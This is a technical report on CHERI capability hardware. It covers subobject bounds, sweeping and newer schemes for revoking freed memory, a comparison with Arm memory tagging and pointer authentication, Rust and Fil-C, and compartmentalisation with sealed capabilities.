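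The CHERI Alliance's *Explore Subobject Bounds* contains an exercise with the same layout, a 128-byte array followed by an integer. The program writes one byte past the end of the array, and the normal settings allow it. A compiler option can narrow the bounds whenever a program takes a pointer to a field. According to the CHERI Alliance's *Answers*, the pointer's bounds then shrink from 132 bytes to 128, and the hardware stops the extra write.

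The option is off by default because some correct programs move from a field to the object around it. In many C linked lists, for example, each object contains a field that links it to the next one, and the program finds the whole object by subtracting the field's offset from a pointer to that field. If the bounds cover only the field, the program cannot reach the rest of the object. Programmers have to find such fields before they can mark them as exceptions.

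Rounding can also make a pointer to one field of a structure cover the field before it. Suppose a structure begins with an 8-byte header, followed by a buffer of 1,000,001 bytes. Even if the structure starts at a multiple of 1,024, the buffer starts 8 bytes later, so the hardware rounds its base down to the start of the structure. A pointer to the buffer then covers the header too, even after its bounds are narrowed. The compiler does not add padding between the fields to avoid this, since that would change the structure's layout and could use a lot of memory. The programmer can instead allocate the buffer separately and keep a pointer to it in the structure.

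The CHERI project is considering turning on some field bounds by default. *Bounds imprecision, sub-object bounds, and custom allocators*, from CTSRD-CHERI's project documentation, describes work to make them reliable through stricter bounds-setting instructions and optional padding. Early experiments with the CheriBSD kernel suggest that this may require only modest code changes. Arrays whose length is known only at run time have caused most of the difficulty.

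## How freed memory is kept out of reach

When a C program calls `free`, the allocator records that the block is available, but the program's pointer is a capability that keeps its address, bounds, permissions and tag. The hardware does not clear the tag, because no code has forged, widened or overwritten the capability. If the allocator then gives the same block to another part of the program, the old pointer passes every check and gives access to the new owner's data.

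The rules described so far weaken use-after-free attacks but do not prevent them. The attacker can no longer make the program jump to an address received from the network, but if the reused block holds another user's session, the attacker can still use the old pointer to read or change that user's details.

Programs copy pointers freely, so clearing the tag on one pointer leaves its copies usable. Copies of a session pointer may sit in a register, a list of open sessions, another thread's stack and a half-finished request to the kernel. Older capability systems often dealt with this through indirection. A pointer led to an entry in a protected table, and deleting the entry disabled every copy at once, but each access required a table lookup. CHERI avoids the lookup by keeping the bounds and permissions in the pointer itself, but then nothing records where the copies are. Revocation means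 making every remaining capability to a freed object unusable. Nyman and Gülmez (2026) point out in *Scaling CHERI Use After Free Protection to Millions of Allocations* that the system therefore has to find each one in memory.

CHERI makes the search for pointers to freed memory dependable because its tags identify every valid pointer. On an ordinary processor, software cannot tell a pointer from an integer with the same value, so erasing every match could corrupt unrelated data. Monotonicity also keeps a pointer's base inside the object it was derived from, even if the pointer's address moves outside, so the base shows which object the pointer belongs to.

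### Quarantine and sweeping

*Cornucopia*, published in 2020, built such a search into CheriBSD. Suppose a program frees the 64-byte buffer at address 8192:

1. The allocator puts the block in quarantine, where no other part of the program can receive it.
2. The allocator marks the block in a shadow bitmap, which has one bit for every 16 bytes of memory. Here it sets four bits, numbers 512 to 515.
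3. When the quarantine reaches a set size, typically a quarter of the heap (the memory that `malloc` manages), the allocator asks the kernel for a sweep.
4. The kernel goes through the program's memory. For each valid capability, it looks up the bit for the capability's base and clears the tag if that bit is 1.
5. After the sweep, the allocator clears the four bits and makes the block available again.

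One sweep can handle thousands of freed objects, and the kernel can skip pages that hold no capabilities. *MMU based revocation* (Kurd, 2026) describes a mark that the processor sets on a page when a program stores a valid capability there. The allocator's own wide capability has to survive the sweep, so it carries a software-defined permission. The kernel does not revoke capabilities with that permission, and the allocator removes it from every pointer it hands out.

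The program keeps running during most of the sweep, so it can copy an old pointer from page B, which the kernel has not yet reached, to page A, which the kernel has finished. The kernel later clears the tag in B, but the copy in A survives. Cornucopia handled this by stopping the program at the end of each sweep and checking the registers, the recently changed pages and any capabilities the kernel held for the program. In *Cornucopia Reloaded*, Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues (2024) judged these pauses impractical and redesigned the system around a load barrier.

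The load barrier uses a mark in the operating system's record for each page, which shows which sweep last covered that page. The processor holds the mark of the current sweep, and changing it makes every page out of date at once. If the program tries to load a capability from an out-of-date page, the processor interrupts the program and the kernel scans the page before the load goes ahead. In the example, this happens when the program reads page B, so the old pointer loses its tag before the program can copy it.

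CheriBSD has included this system since version 23.11. An object freed during a sweep has to wait for a later one, because the kernel may already have passed some of the pointers to it. The allocator uses a shared counter of completed sweeps to decide when a block can leave quarantine (CheriBSD, *Heap temporal memory safety*). The RISC-V draft includes optional hardware support for the same method. There was some concern that a shortage of spare bits in page records would force a slower version, but *FRESCO* (Gülmez, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft now under review has the five bits needed.

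### Use after free and use after reallocation

Cornucopia and its successor leave a gap between the call to `free` and the sweep. The table shows what happens to an old pointer during that gap and what would happen under strict protection, which blocks access as soon as the program frees the object.

| Moment | Old pointer under Cornucopia Reloaded | Old pointer under strict protection |
|---|---|---|
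| Before `free` | Works | Works |
| After `free`, before the block has a new owner | Works until a sweep clears its tag | Fails |
| After the block has a new owner | Fails | Fails |

Researchers call an access in the last row a use-after-reallocation. Cornucopia Reloaded stops all of these on the heap, but it does not stop every use-after-free. In the session example from the start of the report, the allocator cannot give the session's block to `msg` while a usable copy of `s` exists. The faulty line still runs, but it calls `log_out` as the programmer intended, so the attacker gains nothing.

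During this gap, the old pointer can still read secrets left in the freed block, and the use-after-free bug stays hidden from the programmer. *PoisonCap* (Wang, Rugg and colleagues, 2026) describes filling freed memory with zeros as best practice. This removes the secrets but not the bug.

Test results depend heavily on whether a program uses a freed pointer before or after the memory is reallocated. *PICASSO* (Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Juliet, a collection of small faulty programs from the US standards institute NIST. In its normal configuration, Cornucopia detected none of the use-after-free cases. It detected all of them when it swept after every call to `free`, but that is far too slow for normal use. Missing these cases is less serious than it sounds, because the programs use the old pointer before the memory is reallocated. In the PoisonCap tests, Wang and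 colleagues used a newer set of generated programs, eight of which ran as intended. Four used the pointer after reallocation, and Cornucopia's revocation stopped them. The other four used it earlier, and only PoisonCap's new mechanism caught them.

### The load filter in small chips

CHERIoT, a CHERI design for 32-bit microcontrollers, provides strict protection by having the hardware read its bitmap, which has one bit for every eight bytes of heap. Whenever the processor loads a capability from memory, a circuit called the load filter decodes the capability's base and reads the matching bit. If the bit is 1, the filter clears the capability's tag before the program can use the value. Once the allocator has set the bits for a freed object, the program can no longer load a working pointer to it.

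CHERIoT still needs quarantine because if the allocator cleared the bits and reused the block straight away, old pointers to it in memory would start working again. A sweep has to remove them first. OpenTitan, an open-source project for security chips, uses a separate circuit for the sweep. According to OpenTitan's *CHERIoT Memory Subsystem Technical Specification*, the circuit clears the tag of every capability whose base is marked and signals the processor when it finishes. It can work in the background without a load barrier because the filter prevents the program from loading an old pointer and storing it somewhere the sweep has passed. The bitmap also needs protection, since an attacker who could clear its bits could make old pointers work again.

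The filter works well when memory is small and on the same chip as the processor. A 256 KiB heap needs only a 4 KiB bitmap. At the same ratio, 16 GiB of memory would need a 256 MiB bitmap, far more than a typical cache can hold, so loading a pointer could often require an extra read from main memory. PICASSO and PoisonCap both consider the filter unsuitable for larger processors for this reason.

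### Immediate protection on larger processors

Four designs from 2026 bring strict heap protection to larger processors in different ways. Their developers all used emulators and CHERI-Toooba, a research processor that they ran on an FPGA (a chip with reconfigurable circuits) at 25 MHz, about a hundredth of Morello's speed. They measured running time mainly with SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of benchmark programs, and compared it with that of CHERI without revocation. The most demanding of these programs is omnetpp, a network simulator that makes about 130 million allocations in the version they mostly used.

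PoisonCap keeps quarantine and sweeping but also blocks access to freed memory before the sweep. When a program frees an object, the allocator fills it with "poison" capabilities, tagged values that block access to the memory they occupy. If the program then uses an old pointer to that memory, loads raise an exception and the hardware discards writes. Each poison capability records the freed object's bounds, and a pointer with wider bounds can still access the memory, so the allocator can manage the block.

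The same rule protects custom allocators, such as those in Apache, PostgreSQL and SQLite. Cornucopia's single bitmap covers only whole blocks from `malloc`, so it misses pointers to smaller objects that a custom allocator has freed. Wang and colleagues adapted one of SQLite's allocators to poison such objects. The sweep then revoked pointers to them but left the allocator's own pointers intact.

PoisonCap can also stop a program from reading new memory before writing to it, but this is not yet practical because existing CheriBSD programs often copy partly filled buffers. PoisonCap added 1.1% to the processor's logic and took no longer than Cornucopia with zeroing. Its one loophole is that when a program writes through an old pointer and immediately reads the value back, the processor may supply the value before checking the write.

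PICASSO returns to the older idea of a table, but keeps only one bit for each allocation. Each pointer from `malloc` carries a 21-bit identifier, which every copy inherits, and the bit records whether that identifier is still valid. If a program frees a session with identifier 5,000, the allocator marks 5,000 as invalid, and every copy of the pointer stops working at once. The allocator can reuse the memory immediately because the next object there gets a different identifier.

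A 21-bit identifier has about 2 million possible values, and the table takes up 256 KiB per process. The allocator cannot reuse an invalid identifier until a sweep has removed the old pointers that carry it. By default, it starts a sweep when fewer than 1% of the identifiers are left. On omnetpp, PICASSO reduced the number of sweeps from 2,792 under Cornucopia to 76. The program took 38% longer and used up to 80% more memory with PICASSO, compared with 268% longer under Cornucopia. Across the SPEC programs, PICASSO added about 5% to running time and 8% to memory use, while Cornucopia added 11% and 34%.

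The number of identifiers also limits how many objects can exist at once. *CHERI-D* (Wang, Rugg and colleagues, 2026) reports that PICASSO could not run omnetpp with its larger standard input, which needs about 2.17 million live objects.

CHERI-D avoids this limit by storing an 8-bit identifier in memory near each object. The identifier lies outside the bounds of the program's pointer, so CHERI's spatial protection keeps the program from changing it. The pointer carries a copy of the identifier and the original's location, and the hardware compares the two identifiers on each access. When the program frees an object with identifier 5, the allocator changes the original to 6, and any access through a pointer that still carries 5 fails. The allocator can go through 254 identifiers for a block this way before it has to quarantine the block and wait for a sweep.

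The CHERI-D prototype needed only 12 sweeps for omnetpp and added 1.6% to running time across the SPEC programs. In the same tests, PICASSO added 5.8% and Cornucopia 13.3%. But CHERI-D protects only objects up to 4 KiB in this way and relies on Cornucopia for larger ones. Larger objects made up more than 99% of SQLite's heap, so in SQLite's case sweeps fell only from 267 to 242.

Comparing numbers between papers is riskier than comparing them within one. Cornucopia slowed omnetpp by 105% in the CHERI-D tests and by 268% in the PICASSO tests, although both teams used one core of the same processor design and both counted 2,792 sweeps.

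Both designs have a more serious problem on processors with several cores. To save time, each core keeps its own copies of recently used identifiers or table entries. If one core frees an object, another may keep using its outdated copy and accept an old pointer to that object. Wang, Woodruff and Moore (2026) demonstrated this with a two-core test in *CHERI-D Reincarnate*. Their draft design discards an outdated copy when another core changes the original.

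CHERI-D Reincarnate also gives each block two places for an identifier. When one identifier runs out, the allocator switches to the other and keeps using the memory, and the exhausted identifier waits for a sweep. The design covers objects up to 1 GiB. When the program frees a larger object, the operating system immediately removes its pages from the program's address space. SQLite needed one sweep instead of 267, and swaptions, a financial program that allocates heavily, needed 7 instead of 9,516.

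With the circuits that keep the cores consistent, the overhead is between 2.5% and 3.2% on SPEC and about 1% on SQLite, which is still low. The headline figures of 1.7% on SPEC and 0.7% on SQLite come from a version without those circuits.

### Pointers to finished functions

Heap protection does not cover local variables, which live on the stack. A function's local variables occupy a stretch of the stack called its frame. When the function returns, the next function the program calls uses the same memory. A pointer to an old local variable can then reach the new function's data, which is a use-after-return:

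```c
int *saved;
void start(void) { int count = 0; saved = &count; }
/* after start() returns, *saved belongs to some other function */
```

Compilers reliably warn about a function that returns such a pointer directly, but often miss one that stores it elsewhere, as here. Earlier CHERI designs for larger processors did not address the problem, partly because researchers considered these bugs rare and hard to exploit. Gülmez, Jordan and colleagues disagree, citing recent vulnerabilities of medium and high severity. They argue that if even one kind of memory is left unprotected, attackers can still target it.

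CHERIoT prevents programs from storing pointers to the stack in global variables or on the heap. This blocks the example above, but it also breaks the rules of standard C. FRESCO, which extends PICASSO, lets programs store these pointers anywhere and disables them when the function returns. On entry to a function, the program gives the stack pointer a new identifier, which every pointer to that function's variables inherits. On return, the program marks the identifier as invalid.

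Functions return far more often than programs free memory, so 2 million identifiers would run out quickly. FRESCO therefore uses a compiler analysis to protect only functions whose local pointers might outlive them. In omnetpp, only 111 of about 2,200 functions needed protection, which cut protected calls from about 7 billion to 4 million. FRESCO also divides memory into segments, each with its own table and its own 2 million identifiers. This removes PICASSO's limit on live objects, and omnetpp runs with its larger input.

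Gülmez and colleagues tested FRESCO on known stack bugs in three programs and on an attack that Microsoft had developed against a browser's JavaScript engine. FRESCO stopped all of them. With heap and stack protection both on, it added about 4% to running time on SPEC and 10% on SQLite, and reduced PostgreSQL's throughput by 13.8%. SQLite also used about 90% more memory. FRESCO does not detect a pointer that outlives its variable while the function is still running, for example after a loop ends, because all the variables in a frame share one identifier.

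The table compares the designs for larger processors. Time and memory are average increases on SPEC, and logic is the increase over a CHERI processor without the feature.

| Design | Protects | Old pointer fails | Extra logic | Extra time | Extra memory | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornucopia Reloaded | Heap | After a sweep | None (baseline) | 8–13% | 34% | Morello chip, FPGA |
| PoisonCap | Heap, including programs' own allocators | Immediately | 1.1% | Same as Cornucopia with zeroing | Quarantine, as in Cornucopia | Emulator, FPGA (two cores) |
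| PICASSO | Heap | Immediately | 4.7% | 5–6% | 8% | Emulator, FPGA (one core) |
| CHERI-D | Heap, objects up to 4 KiB | Immediately | 2.1% | 1.6% | Less frequent quarantine, same peak | Emulator, FPGA (one core) |
| CHERI-D Reincarnate | Heap | Immediately | 6–7% | 2.5–3.2% | Much smaller quarantine | Emulator, FPGA (two cores) |
| FRESCO | Heap and stack | Immediately | 5.0% | 4% | 18% | Emulator, FPGA |

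### Is sweeping good enough?

In the PICASSO paper, Gülmez and colleagues call sweeping "the most contested aspect of CHERI", citing a 2024 report by Google engineers. They themselves object that it makes programs respond unevenly, ties up memory and hides bugs. When they ran PostgreSQL under Cornucopia on one core, there was a delay about every 20 transactions, and the slowest 1% of transactions took more than four times as long as normal. They add that production allocators such as LLVM's Scudo turn quarantine off by default because of its overhead.

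Quarantine slows programs down even when no sweep runs. Allocators tend to hand out the most recently freed block, because it is probably still in the cache, and quarantine prevents this. In the CHERI-D paper, Wang and colleagues allocated and freed a small object 100,000 times without triggering a sweep. Cornucopia took 2.9 times as long as an unprotected allocator and had 18 times as many last-level cache misses. CHERI-D took about 1.5 times as long as the unprotected allocator.

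The main argument for sweeping is that it adds no checks to ordinary memory accesses. PICASSO and CHERI-D have to check an identifier whenever a program uses a heap pointer, which also takes time. On SQLite, PICASSO needed no sweeps but still added 8% to running time. Cornucopia made 272 sweeps and added only slightly more, 11%.

The worst slowdowns from sweeping were measured on a single core, where the program has to stop while the kernel sweeps. The PICASSO paper acknowledges that this overstates the slowdown. With a second core to do the sweeping, Cornucopia's slowdown on omnetpp fell from 268% to 90%. In CHERI-D Reincarnate's two-core tests, Cornucopia slowed SQLite by only 4.3% and had little effect on most of the multithreaded programs.

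PoisonCap accepts that Cornucopia gives strong protection against attacks that depend on memory reuse, even though it misses accesses made before the freed memory is reused. The critics still rely on sweeping, since all the 2026 designs eventually fall back on it, and PICASSO calls it a "necessary evil". Jonathan Woodruff of Cambridge has worked on both sides, and co-wrote Cornucopia Reloaded, PICASSO, PoisonCap and both CHERI-D papers.

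Sweeping seems good enough for programs that allocate moderately and have a spare core. It seems less suitable for busy servers that must respond quickly and for developers who want to catch every use-after-free. The newer designs look better for both, but nobody has yet shown that they work well on a fast processor with many cores. A 25 MHz processor spends fewer cycles waiting for main memory than a modern chip does, so the FPGA results may understate the slowdown from extra memory traffic, both for sweeps and for identifier checks that miss the cache.

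## How capabilities differ from memory tagging and other defences

CHERI's closest alternative is Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), announced in 2018 and already in phones, laptops and servers. MTE can catch overflows and uses of freed memory, and it keeps pointers at 64 bits. The word "tag" means different things in the two designs. CHERI's validity tag is a single bit that shows whether a capability is genuine, while MTE's allocation tag is a number from 0 to 15 that the processor compares with a number in the pointer.

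### How memory tagging works

MTE divides memory into 16-byte blocks and gives each block a 4-bit allocation tag. The pointer carries its own 4-bit tag in its top byte, which the processor ignores when it looks up the address. A call to `malloc(64)` works like this:

1. The allocator picks four free blocks, starting at address 8192.
2. It asks the processor for a random tag and gets, say, 4.
3. It sets the allocation tag of all four blocks to 4.
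4. It returns a pointer with address 8192 and tag 4.

Whenever the program reads or writes through a pointer, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the allocation tag. Arm likens the allocation tag to a lock and the pointer's tag to a key.

In synchronous mode, a mismatch causes an exception and blocks the access. In asynchronous mode, the access goes ahead and the processor sets a flag, which the operating system usually checks when the program next calls the kernel. This is often faster, but Brand (2023), of Google's Project Zero, showed that an attack can finish before the kernel checks the flag. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, which describes the company's 2025 tagging scheme, rejects asynchronous mode for this reason. A third mode checks loads synchronously and stores asynchronously. In *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)*, Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026)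 consider this a poor choice for security because stores cause most memory corruption.

### The odds of guessing a tag

If an attacker directs a pointer at the wrong object and the tags are random, they match with a chance of 1/16, or 6.25%. The chance that at least one of *n* independent guesses succeeds is

1 − (15/16)^*n*.

For 10 guesses this is about 48%, and for 47 guesses it is about 95%.

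These figures can make tagging look weaker than it is, because they are based on an attacker who can keep guessing. In synchronous mode, a wrong guess normally crashes the program, so the first attempt is 15 times as likely to crash it as to succeed. An attack that must guess two independent tags in the same run has a 1 in 256 chance of succeeding. Noh and colleagues argue that this matters most for expensive spyware, whose makers rely on using the same exploit many times without being noticed. A crash can alert the victim, and the crash report can lead the vendor to the bug.

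Some programs give attackers more guesses, as a server may restart automatically after each crash. Brand also found that when the Linux kernel encountered a wrong tag while handling a program's request, it returned an error instead of stopping the program, so the program could try again.

The formula also assumes that the allocator picks every tag at random. An allocator can instead always give neighbouring objects different tags, for example by alternating odd and even ones. An overflow that runs straight into the next object then fails every time. However, alternating leaves each object only eight possible tags, so the chance that two odd-tagged or two even-tagged objects match rises to 1/8.

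*Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne® Processors* (Kaushik, Madhav and colleagues, 2025) cites Microsoft's analysis of its own reported vulnerabilities. About 13% were overflows into a neighbouring heap object, which tagging can stop with certainty. Tagging offers only probabilistic protection against use-after-free bugs, which made up about 26%, and other out-of-bounds heap accesses, about 27%.

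### How tags leak

Random tags protect a program only as long as attackers don't know them. Speculative execution can let an attacker test a guess without risking a crash, because a wrong tag causes no exception if the processor runs the access early and then discards it. On some chips, however, right and wrong tags affect the cache or the timing of other memory accesses differently. An attacker who can measure the difference can try all 16 tags unnoticed and then use the right one.

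Brand looked for such a leak in pre-production hardware and did not find one. Two other groups later found leaks independently. With such a leak, an attacker needs only one guess. VUSec, a security research group in Amsterdam, detected wrong tags through the contention they cause inside the processor. In *TIKTAG*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) recovered tags on Google's Pixel 8 phones in under four seconds, with a success rate above 95%, and used them to bypass tag-based protection in Chrome and the Linux kernel.

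Arm replied that revealing a tag "is not considered a compromise of the principles of the architecture", SecurityWeek reported. Arm had never expected tags to be secret from software in the same address space, and had not designed random tagging as a full defence against an attacker who can interact with the program. Its original description of MTE likewise covers programs that process malicious data but excludes malicious software. This position is consistent, but it gives little assurance to developers of browsers that run strangers' scripts in the same process as the browser's own code.

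VUSec developed StickyTags, which doesn't rely on keeping tags secret. It groups objects of similar size and gives them tags in a fixed rotation. If each object has a 64-byte slot, the same tag recurs every 1,024 bytes, so an overflow would have to jump over 15 other slots to reach a matching tag. On a Pixel 8 Pro, StickyTags slowed the SPEC CPU2006 benchmarks by 4.0% while protecting both heap and stack, compared with 20.2% for existing tools that used random tags. However, a slot keeps its tag when the program reuses it, so an old pointer to a freed object still matches.

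### Apple's scheme and later Arm designs

Apple chose to keep tags secret in Memory Integrity Enforcement, which first shipped in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in September 2025. It always checks tags synchronously and covers the kernel and more than 70 other system processes. It is available on A19 and M5 processors or later, and apps from other developers can use it too.

Tagging is only one layer of the scheme. Apple's allocators put objects of different types in separate groups of pages, which makes it hard for an attacker to replace a freed object with one of another type. Tags then separate small objects within each group. Apple also worked with Arm on a revised version of MTE, published in 2022. In the original, the hardware did not check accesses to untagged memory, such as global variables, so an overflow from a tagged object could reach that memory. The revised version makes this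 much harder.

Apple took three measures against leaks:

- It designed its chips so that tag values cannot influence speculative execution.
- The operating system frequently reseeds the random generator that chooses tags, so that attackers cannot predict them.
- A further measure limits what attackers can learn through Spectre variant 1, an older speculative attack that can read tags out of memory. Apple estimates that an attacker would typically need 25 or more suitable code sequences to make an exploit work more than 95% of the time.

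Apple's attack team tried to rebuild six real exploit chains against the new scheme and failed, even after substituting other bugs. Overflows inside a single allocation can still succeed, but Apple describes them as extremely rare.

In May 2026 the security firm Calif announced the first public exploit of the macOS kernel on an M5 chip with Apple's memory tagging switched on. The exploit gave an ordinary local user full control of the computer. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview helped find the two bugs and develop the exploit, which was working six days after the bugs were found. Apple fixed them in macOS 26.6, according to Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*. An exploit can sometimes avoid the tag check, so this one doesn't prove that Apple's tags leaked. But it does show that even this elaborate form of tagging only makes attacks harder, which is how Apple itself presents it.

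Arm's next version of memory tagging mainly reduces the memory needed to store tags. *Future Architecture Technologies* (Weidmann, 2025) describes a Virtual Tagging Extension that attaches tags to a program's virtual addresses instead of to physical memory, so the system has to store tags only for pages that use them. Applications work with tags as before. Tagging is also coming to x86 processors, whose makers announced a feature called ChkTag in late 2025.

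### An overflow and a use-after-free under both schemes

The 64-byte buffer from the earlier example starts at address 8192, and an encryption key is stored directly after it, at 8256. Suppose MTE gives the buffer tag 4 and the key tag 9. If the program reads `buf[64]`, the processor raises an exception because the pointer's tag does not match the key's. CHERI also stops this read, because it goes past the capability's top.

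The schemes differ if the attacker controls the index and chooses `buf[5000]`, which is inside a distant object. MTE misses this read one time in 16 on average, and an attacker who has learned the tags can choose an object that also has tag 4. CHERI stops the read every time, whatever the attacker knows, because the address is outside the pointer's bounds.

Whether each scheme catches a small overrun depends on how precisely it tracks an object's size. If the buffer is only 60 bytes long, `buf[60]` lies in the same 16-byte block as the last valid bytes, so MTE allows the access. CHERI can set the bounds to exactly 60 bytes and block the access. MTE is more precise for large objects. It rounds an object of 1,000,001 bytes up to 1,000,016, while the CHERI format described earlier rounds it up to 1,000,448. In both cases, the extra bytes are normally unused padding.

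In the use-after-free example from the start of the report, the pointer `s` and the session's memory might both have tag 4. When the program frees the session, an MTE allocator can change the memory's tag to 11. The old pointer then stops working immediately, which is better than CHERI with Cornucopia, where it keeps working until the next sweep.

MTE becomes less reliable once the allocator reuses the memory for `msg`. If the allocator picks a new random tag, the tag has a 1/16 chance of being 4 again, and then the attack succeeds. The allocator can avoid repeating the most recent tag, but with only 16 values a busy program will soon reuse an old one. Cornucopia avoids this risk because a sweep disables every copy of `s` before the allocator reuses the memory.

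Capabilities and memory tagging can work together. Version 9 of the CHERI specification includes a design that changes a small version number each time a program frees a block, and sweeps memory only after using up all the numbers. This would give immediate protection without the 1/16 chance of missing a bad access. Gülmez and colleagues noted in the PICASSO paper that nobody had yet produced a practical implementation.

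### What each scheme costs and controls

| | Arm MTE | CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Random tags must stay secret | None needed |
| Granularity | 16-byte blocks | Single bytes for small objects, larger steps for large ones |
| Authority over code | None, since a tag carries no permissions | Each capability limits reading, writing and execution |
| Compartments | Not a design goal | A design goal |
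| Extra memory | About 3% for tags, or none on some servers | Less than 1% for tags, plus pointers of twice the size |
| Recompilation | Needed for the stack, usually not for the heap | Needed for all pure-capability code |
| Devices | Pixel phones, recent iPhones and Macs, AmpereOne servers | Prototypes such as Morello, embedded designs such as CHERIoT |

The difference in authority matters most when some of the code is hostile. An MTE pointer is an ordinary number, and a program can change both its address and its tag. MTE also has instructions for reading and setting allocation tags, which allocators need but a malicious plugin in the same process could also use. Noh and colleagues tested MTE as a way to isolate untrusted code and found no clear speed advantage over existing software methods.

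Arm is developing a separate feature, Permission Overlay Extension version 2, for isolation within a process. It labels each page of memory and lets the permissions depend on which code is running. In Weidmann's example, a browser compiles a web page's script into machine code and runs it in the browser's own process, but the processor prevents that code from changing the browser's data or making system calls. This is much closer to CHERI's compartments, but it works on whole pages and uses tables that the kernel controls. CHERI can restrict access to a single small object, and a program can create the restricted pointer without calling the kernel.

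MTE's memory cost comes from storing 4 bits for every 16 bytes of data:

4 / (128 + 4) = 3.03%.

Arm's standard memory tagging design reserves about 240 MB for tags on a phone with 8 GB of memory, whether or not programs use tagging. Kaushik and colleagues describe how AmpereOne, a server processor, avoids this by storing tags in bits that its memory normally uses for error correction. CHERI needs a quarter as many tag bits, though its larger pointers usually affect memory use more.

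Tag checks also slow programs down, by amounts that vary greatly between chips. Noh and colleagues ran SPEC CPU2006 with synchronous checks. The average slowdown was 56% on the Pixel 8's fastest core and 10% on AmpereOne. One program took 6.64 times as long on the Pixel core, which made each store wait for the one before it. On selected programs from the newer SPEC CPU2017, the average slowdown was only 3% on AmpereOne and 2% on Apple's M5, though compiling one file took 29% longer on the M5. The Pixel's worst results therefore reflect one chip design and are a poor guide to how much tagging slows programs in general.

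Memory tagging is much easier to apply to existing software than CHERI. Arm added heap tagging to Linux by changing the kernel and the C library, and existing programs that load this library at run time benefit without recompilation. That matters because, as Arm noted, the Debian version of Linux alone contains over half a billion lines of code. Programmers adopting CHERI have to recompile their code and fix any that relies on the C habits described earlier. However, tagging protects users only when it is switched on. Google shipped the Pixel 8 with tagging off by default and later offered it to users at high risk of attack, while Apple switched it on for everyone with a new iPhone.

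### Pointer authentication

Pointer authentication protects pointers against tampering but does not check what they access. One instruction calculates a short cryptographic signature from the pointer and a secret key, and stores it in the pointer's unused upper bits. Another instruction checks the signature before the program uses the pointer. Compilers add these instructions, mainly for return addresses and function pointers, so programs must be recompiled to benefit. Arm's *A-profile architectures* recommends combining the feature with branch target indicators, which limit where a jump can land, to stop attackers from stringing together fragments of existing code.

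Pointer authentication, which Apple introduced in 2018, makes memory errors harder to exploit but does not prevent them. For example, an overflow can set the variable `logged_in` to true without changing a pointer, so there is no signature to check.

Like random tagging, pointer authentication relies on secrets. Apple acknowledges that timing differences in its first implementation could reveal valid signatures. Another weakness let attackers bypass the check if they could already read and write memory freely. Apple fixed it in May 2024, but in November 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, as RodHat's *CISA adds Apple CVE-2024-27834 to KEV* (2026) reports.

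Arm recommends using pointer authentication with MTE, because MTE assumes that attackers cannot control the stack pointer. Pointer authentication would add less to pure-capability CHERI code, where the validity tag already shows whether a pointer is genuine without depending on a secret. It could still help protect integer pointers in hybrid code.

### Rust and Fil-C

Rust prevents most memory errors before a program runs. Its compiler tracks which part of the program owns each object and rejects code in which a reference could outlive the object it refers to. The compiler also adds a bounds check to any array access it cannot prove safe. Most of Rust's safety checks therefore add no overhead while the program runs. The main burden is the work of writing code in Rust or rewriting existing code.

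The guarantee covers only safe Rust. Programmers can mark sections of code as `unsafe` to do things the compiler cannot check, and many Rust programs also call C libraries. On an ordinary processor, an overflow in one of those libraries can overwrite the Rust program's data. CHERI complements Rust here because it can put bounds on the library's pointers. Rust catches many mistakes while the code is being written, whereas CHERI typically turns them into crashes at run time. For new code, Android's results make a strong case for starting with Rust whether or not the processor has CHERI.

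Fil-C makes existing C and C++ programs memory-safe on ordinary processors. Its compiler adds checks in software, so programs need extra instructions for work that CHERI does in hardware. Programmers have to recompile the libraries too, and the project supplies adapted versions of two standard C libraries. On a CHERI processor, Fil-C would largely duplicate the hardware's checks, so it is more useful where no such processor is available.

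Inline assembly, which is machine instructions written directly in C code, shows how far this approach can go. It is common in cryptographic code, and compilers normally accept it without checking what it does. Fil-C used to reject nearly all of it. Fil-C's *Memory Safe Inline Assembly* describes a pre-release feature that analyses each fragment and accepts it only if its effects match what the programmer declared. Fil-C still rejects fragments that access memory, jump elsewhere or contain anything it does not recognise.

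Rust and Fil-C can enforce their rules only on code that their own compilers have processed. If a program loads a plugin that someone else has already compiled, the plugin's instructions can ignore those rules and write anywhere in the process's memory. A CHERI processor checks every instruction, whichever compiler produced it, so it can confine the plugin to the capabilities that the program gives it.

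## How compartments confine a component

A photo viewer usually relies on another developer's library to decompress images. The library reads complicated data from strangers, so it is a likely place for an exploitable bug. It needs only the compressed bytes, a buffer for the result and some working memory, but on an ordinary processor it can also reach everything else in the process. A CHERI compartment is a part of a program that can reach only the memory and functions for which it holds capabilities. The viewer can therefore run the library in a compartment and give it capabilities only for what it needs.

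### What running code can reach

A compartment is limited to the capabilities its code can reach, starting with those in the registers and including any it can load through them. In *Adopting Memory-Safety and Fine-Grained Compartmentalisation with CHERI*, a talk published in August 2026, David Chisnall treats everything reachable this way as one protection domain. Chisnall is one of CHERIoT's main designers and a co-founder of SCI Semiconductor, which makes CHERI processors.

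Two domains can overlap. If the viewer and the library both hold a capability for the image buffer, they share that buffer, and the rest of their memory stays separate. But a single stray capability can expose much more than the buffer. If the viewer leaves a pointer to its list of accounts there, and the library can load capabilities from the buffer, the library can reach the list and everything it points to.

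CHERI's central guarantee stops this set from growing while the library runs. But control must eventually return to the viewer, which holds capabilities that the library must not have. CHERI therefore has to let authority increase in a way that an attacker inside the library cannot abuse.

### Sealing and sentries

Code can store a sealed capability and pass it around, but cannot use it until it is unsealed. To seal a pointer, a program needs a second capability whose address represents a type number, not a memory location. With a sealing capability for type 5, the program can turn an ordinary pointer into a sealed one of type 5. Only code with an unsealing capability for type 5 can unseal that pointer, and using this capability on a pointer sealed with any other type gives an invalid result.

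Sealing lets one component hand out references to its private data. An encryption library can seal a pointer to the state of a connection and give it to the viewer, which passes it back with each request. The viewer cannot read the keys stored there, and the library can check that it sealed the pointer it gets back. Operating systems usually do this by giving a program a number that refers to an entry in a protected table, as Unix does for open files.

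CHERIoT's small capabilities have room for only seven types of sealed data. *CHERIoT RTOS* (Amar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that gets around this limit. It seals every object with the same hardware type and records a more specific type in a header in front of the object. Unsealing an object this way takes about 45 processor cycles.

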